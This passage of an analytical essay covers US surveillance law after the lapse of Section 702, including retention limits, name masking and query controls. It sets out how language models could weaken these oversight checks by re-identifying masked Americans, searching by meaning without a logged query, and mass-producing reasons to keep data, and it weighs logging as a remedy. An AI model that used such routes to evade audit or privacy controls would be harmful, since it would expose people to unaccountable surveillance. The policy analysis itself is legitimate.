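Congress set a similar limit in Section 309, the 2014 provision that exempts encrypted messages. The section also lets an agency keep a communication longer if it contains foreign intelligence, if it appears to be evidence of a crime, or if the agency reasonably believes that none of the people involved are US persons. The brothers' call from France to Yemen fits the last exception, so Section 309 would not require the NSA to delete it.

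President Biden signed an executive order in October 2022 that required agencies to apply the same retention periods to foreigners' personal information as to Americans'. But a president can revoke such an order without Congress, so foreigners' recordings are less protected than Americans' against a change of policy.

The five-year limit removes the material for which AI would make the most difference. An agency may lawfully still have a call from 2012 that an analyst marked as useful intelligence, but it should normally have deleted by 2017 any call from that year that nobody listened to. An agency that followed the rules would therefore have a large archive of examined calls, but its unexamined backlog would go back only five years, except for encrypted traffic and material that officials chose to keep longer.

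### Who may search it

Analysts face few restrictions when they search Section 702 data for a foreigner. Searching for an American by name, phone number or email address requires a justification and leaves a record. A 2024 law also requires the FBI to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer for most such searches. The FBI does not need a warrant, although one federal district court has held that the Constitution requires one. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes that ruling.

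The rules for data collected under Executive Order 12333 are looser. The executive branch writes them, they vary by agency, and no court supervises them. Just Security reports that the FBI has no specific rules for searching this data for information about Americans and only has to have a "valid purpose" and obey the law.

Agencies mask Americans' names in their reports with labels such as "USP1". A reader who needs the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counted 24,487 identities that the NSA revealed in response to such requests in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before. One report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure caused the increase, so the total is a poor measure of how often officials wanted to identify particular individuals.

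### Where Section 702 stands

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but intelligence agencies are still collecting communications under it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the program's procedures once a year, last did so on March 17, 2026. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, and companies must still comply with the directives they have received.

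After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of the program's current targets would probably not meet that standard. For example, a shipping clerk who unknowingly handles orders for a weapons program may be well worth monitoring but is not an agent of a foreign power.

The transition rules that the Congressional Research Service describes do not require the agencies to delete what they already hold. If Congress does nothing, the stockpile will stop growing from this source and shrink as unreviewed material reaches five years of age.

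The lapse followed a long dispute over reform, which worsened when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily. Many Democrats then withdrew their support. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the restoration to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote before the new Congress arrives, because after that "it's going to be a very different 702".

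Opponents want a warrant requirement before Section 702 is renewed. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought the program for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the program in the defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

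Both sides treat the program as important. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on it. That figure doesn't show how much of the briefing comes from old recordings, and most of the material is probably recent.

If the law expires for good, the executive branch may look for a substitute. In June, Cotton and Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to find other lawful ways to collect on the same targets and, if necessary, draft a new executive order. That could move some surveillance from a program with court oversight to one without it. But an executive order would have trouble replacing the most useful part of Section 702, the power to compel American companies to help.

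### Whether language models defeat the rules

The Brennan Center's essay in Just Security argues that language models weaken all three protections: the five-year limit, the masking of names and the controls on searches. Its argument is based on how the rules and the models work, and it reports no case of an agency using a language model to get around the protections.

The Center is concerned that a model can write reasons for keeping data much faster than people can judge them. Suppose that 100 million unreviewed calls reach the five-year limit in a year and a model proposes keeping 5 percent. An official who spent one minute on each of those 5 million calls would need about 42 working years. In practice the official would have to approve them in batches, so a signature would be very weak evidence that anyone had judged the reasons for keeping a particular call.

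Analysts could also mark more material as valuable from the start because a model might one day find something in it. This seems the most likely of the Center's predictions to come true, because it requires no bad faith. Section 309 makes it easier, since it exempts a communication that has been "affirmatively determined" to contain foreign intelligence and does not say whether a person must make that determination.

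But an agency could also use a model to delete more. It may now keep an American's call to a foreign cousin for five years because nobody has had time to establish that the call is worthless. A model could establish that in the first week. Whether the agency uses the model to keep more or delete more depends on the model's instructions, and agencies have more to fear from deleting a clue than from keeping a family conversation.

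The Center does not discuss what happens to material derived from a recording. After five years an agency might delete a call but keep a model's summary of it, the embedding that makes it searchable, or a speech recognizer trained on it. The limit Congress wrote is for communications and may not cover any of these.

The Center bases its argument about masking on the experiments described earlier, in which models identified people from what they wrote. A report might describe USP1 as a port engineer in Houston who met a foreign minister in May. An analyst could get the person's name from a model without filing an unmasking request. Careful readers could always do this with a search engine, but a model makes the weakness easier to exploit. It could also make the official statistics misleading, because the number of recorded requests might fall while analysts learned more names.

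The rules on searches apply when someone types in an American's identifier. A model that searches by meaning can name an American whose identifier nobody entered, and there may be no record of a search for that person. This argument about searches is the strongest, because something similar has already happened without a language model.

### The filter tools

In 2024, Justice Department lawyers discovered that the FBI was using an "advanced filter function" on Section 702 data. The Brennan Center (2026) says that FBI staff used it without the required approvals or written reasons, and that nobody tracked or audited the searches. According to The American Prospect (2026), such tools let analysts sift the data for people who have communicated with foreign targets. An analyst could therefore start from a foreigner, which is allowed, and narrow the results to one American.

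The FBI stopped using that tool. But the surveillance court's ruling of March 17, 2026 raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Wyden said on the Senate floor that the court had found major compliance problems, and he cited press reports that the administration was appealing instead of fixing the problems (Congressional Record, 2026).

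The ruling is still secret, so outsiders have only these accounts of it. ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of the court's previous annual opinion, from March 2025, about six months after it was issued. This year's opinion had not appeared by early December, almost nine months after the ruling.

The fall in the FBI's searches for Americans is the government's best evidence that the rules work. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, reports 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 percent. ODNI attributes the drop to technical controls, policy changes and individual caution after the 2024 law. The fact sheet also says that the FBI refers possible intentional misconduct to its inspection division.

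The fall in FBI searches is probably real, since the FBI had a strong incentive to search less after the court found "persistent and widespread" violations, including searches for protesters and political donors. Its size is uncertain because the count omits unlogged searches. Wyden (2026) told colleagues that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why.

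The filter tools support the Center's warning, but they also suggest logging as a remedy. The agencies could have logged those searches and didn't. A system that retrieves calls for a language model can record the analyst's question, every search the model runs and every call it opens, which is a fuller record than most people leave. An auditor could then look for questions that repeatedly returned calls involving Americans, even if no one had typed a name.

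The law may already cover a question about protest organizers in Chicago, because it defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or concerning US persons from the stored data. But the extra approval depends on a term associated with a particular American, so the question might not trigger it. Congress could require approval before an analyst opens a result about an American, however the system found it, though the software's identification of Americans would often be a guess.

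The NSA's deputy director described a human approving an AI system before anyone uses it, so an auditor can't use that approval to check what analysts later ask the system. The surveillance court may have considered language models, but any analysis it has written is classified.

### Whether machine review protects privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a respectable case in the Washington Post in 2005 that having software read private messages is better than having people read them. He argued that a computer's initial filtering invades nobody's privacy, because a computer is not sentient, and that it keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data.

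Software can reduce or increase the number of calls that analysts hear, depending on how many it flags. Suppose analysts listen to 100,000 out of 100 million calls a year. If a model screens every call and flags one in 10,000, analysts hear only 10,000, and the public gains some privacy. If the model flags one in 100, analysts have a million calls to check, and the agency has a reason to hire more analysts.

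Posner was writing about software that searched for names and phone numbers. A language model can write a note on each person's debts, illnesses and politics, and an official can read the note without hearing the call. His argument still works for a system that discards irrelevant calls and keeps no notes on them, but not for one that keeps a searchable summary of everybody, because producing those summaries is the part of the reading that people feared.

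### What the AI companies allow

Companies, rather than Congress, have set some of the limits on American agencies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a pilot program that put its Claude model on the military's classified systems. Just Security reports that the contract already banned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon wanted to replace those bans with permission for "any lawful use".

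In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Such terms matter for signals intelligence because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, but the announcement did not specify which agencies would use which models.

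Anthropic's two restrictions would not have stopped the NSA from using Claude on calls between foreigners. The dispute matters for the stockpile because the stockpile also contains Americans' calls.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that no extra restriction was necessary because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. But the government does not count Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 programs as domestic surveillance, since their targets are foreign. It also does not count the data about Americans that it buys from brokers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that AI could assemble such data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". A company and the Pentagon can therefore sign a ban on mass domestic surveillance while disagreeing about whether a model may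 search the NSA's files for information about an American.

A company may also be unable to tell what an agency does with its model. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists had exposed the unit's project. A developer would know even less about how its model was used on a classified network with no outside connection.

On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its framework of safeguards. The replacement requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. The administration planned to issue a new framework in September.

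### Britain and Germany

Other democracies also let agencies collect in bulk, but give judges or independent reviewers a larger role. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a bulk interception warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The warrant lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. Analysts need a separate warrant to pick out the content of a person's communications if that person is known to be in the British Islands, regardless of nationality.

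Germany goes further in protecting foreigners. In May 2020 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution binds the BND, the foreign intelligence service, even when it spies on foreigners abroad. Parliament then created an independent council to review the BND's surveillance in advance.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves bulk collection abroad | The executive branch | A minister and a judicial commissioner | The BND's leadership and an independent council |
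| Usual limit on keeping unexamined material | Five years | Normally two years, under official guidance | Six months for metadata |
| Who gets the most protection | US persons | People in the British Islands | Germans and people in Germany |

German law has mostly required the BND to use search terms to select content during collection, so the service has had little unexamined content. Early in 2026, German news organizations described a draft reform that would let it keep content for up to six months. Analysts could then review a person's calls from before he or she came under suspicion, much as the NSA did in the Bahamas. But the BND would still have no recordings from years ago unless someone had already found a reason to keep them.

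Stronger approval rules do not solve the problem of searching by meaning. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found that Britain's earlier system violated privacy rights, partly because analysts could use search terms linked to identifiable people without prior internal approval. A model may not need such a term to find someone from the subject of a conversation, so European reviewers face the same difficulty as American ones.

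### Whether authoritarian rivals gain from weaker limits

China and Russia have laws on intelligence, but no court in either country publishes rulings against its spies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a Chinese developer could hardly refuse the military as Anthropic did. These conditions plausibly help both countries exploit their stockpiles, but no public study compares what agencies under strict and loose rules have learned from old intercepts.

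Chinese agencies' clearest possible advantage over American ones is that they may have kept more old communications. No known rule required a Chinese agency to delete a dull call it recorded in 2012, while an American agency may have had to delete it. The size of this advantage also depends on storage, since the Chinese agency may have deleted the call anyway to make room.

Rivals of the United States also have an easier time hunting spies at home. A Chinese service looking for a CIA source can search its own citizens' calls without asking a judge. An FBI analyst looking for a Chinese source in Washington is searching for a US person, which American rules restrict most. The FBI can still make the search with internal approval, or ask the court for an order once it has probable cause. But these steps take time, and the FBI can't look for suspects by searching everybody.

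American law does little to restrict surveillance of foreigners abroad. Under the existing rules, the number of Section 702 targets rose by a fifth from 2024 to 2025, according to ODNI, and bulk collection doesn't require a target. The officials who wrote to Congress in November warned about losing the program altogether. The government has published no evidence that the FBI missed a spy or an attack because its searches for information about Americans fell by 94 percent, although the government might keep such a failure secret.

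Looser rules also harm intelligence work. The surveillance court, inspectors general and Congress have repeatedly exposed searches that were improper or badly recorded, and an agency that nobody audits may not learn how often its software flags the wrong person.

The United States could narrow the gap in retention by lengthening the five-year limit, but reformers in Congress want stricter rules. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would set new statutory limits on keeping Section 702 data, according to a summary by Congress Docket. A longer limit would help only with recordings that agencies still have, not with a 2012 call that the NSA deleted in 2017.
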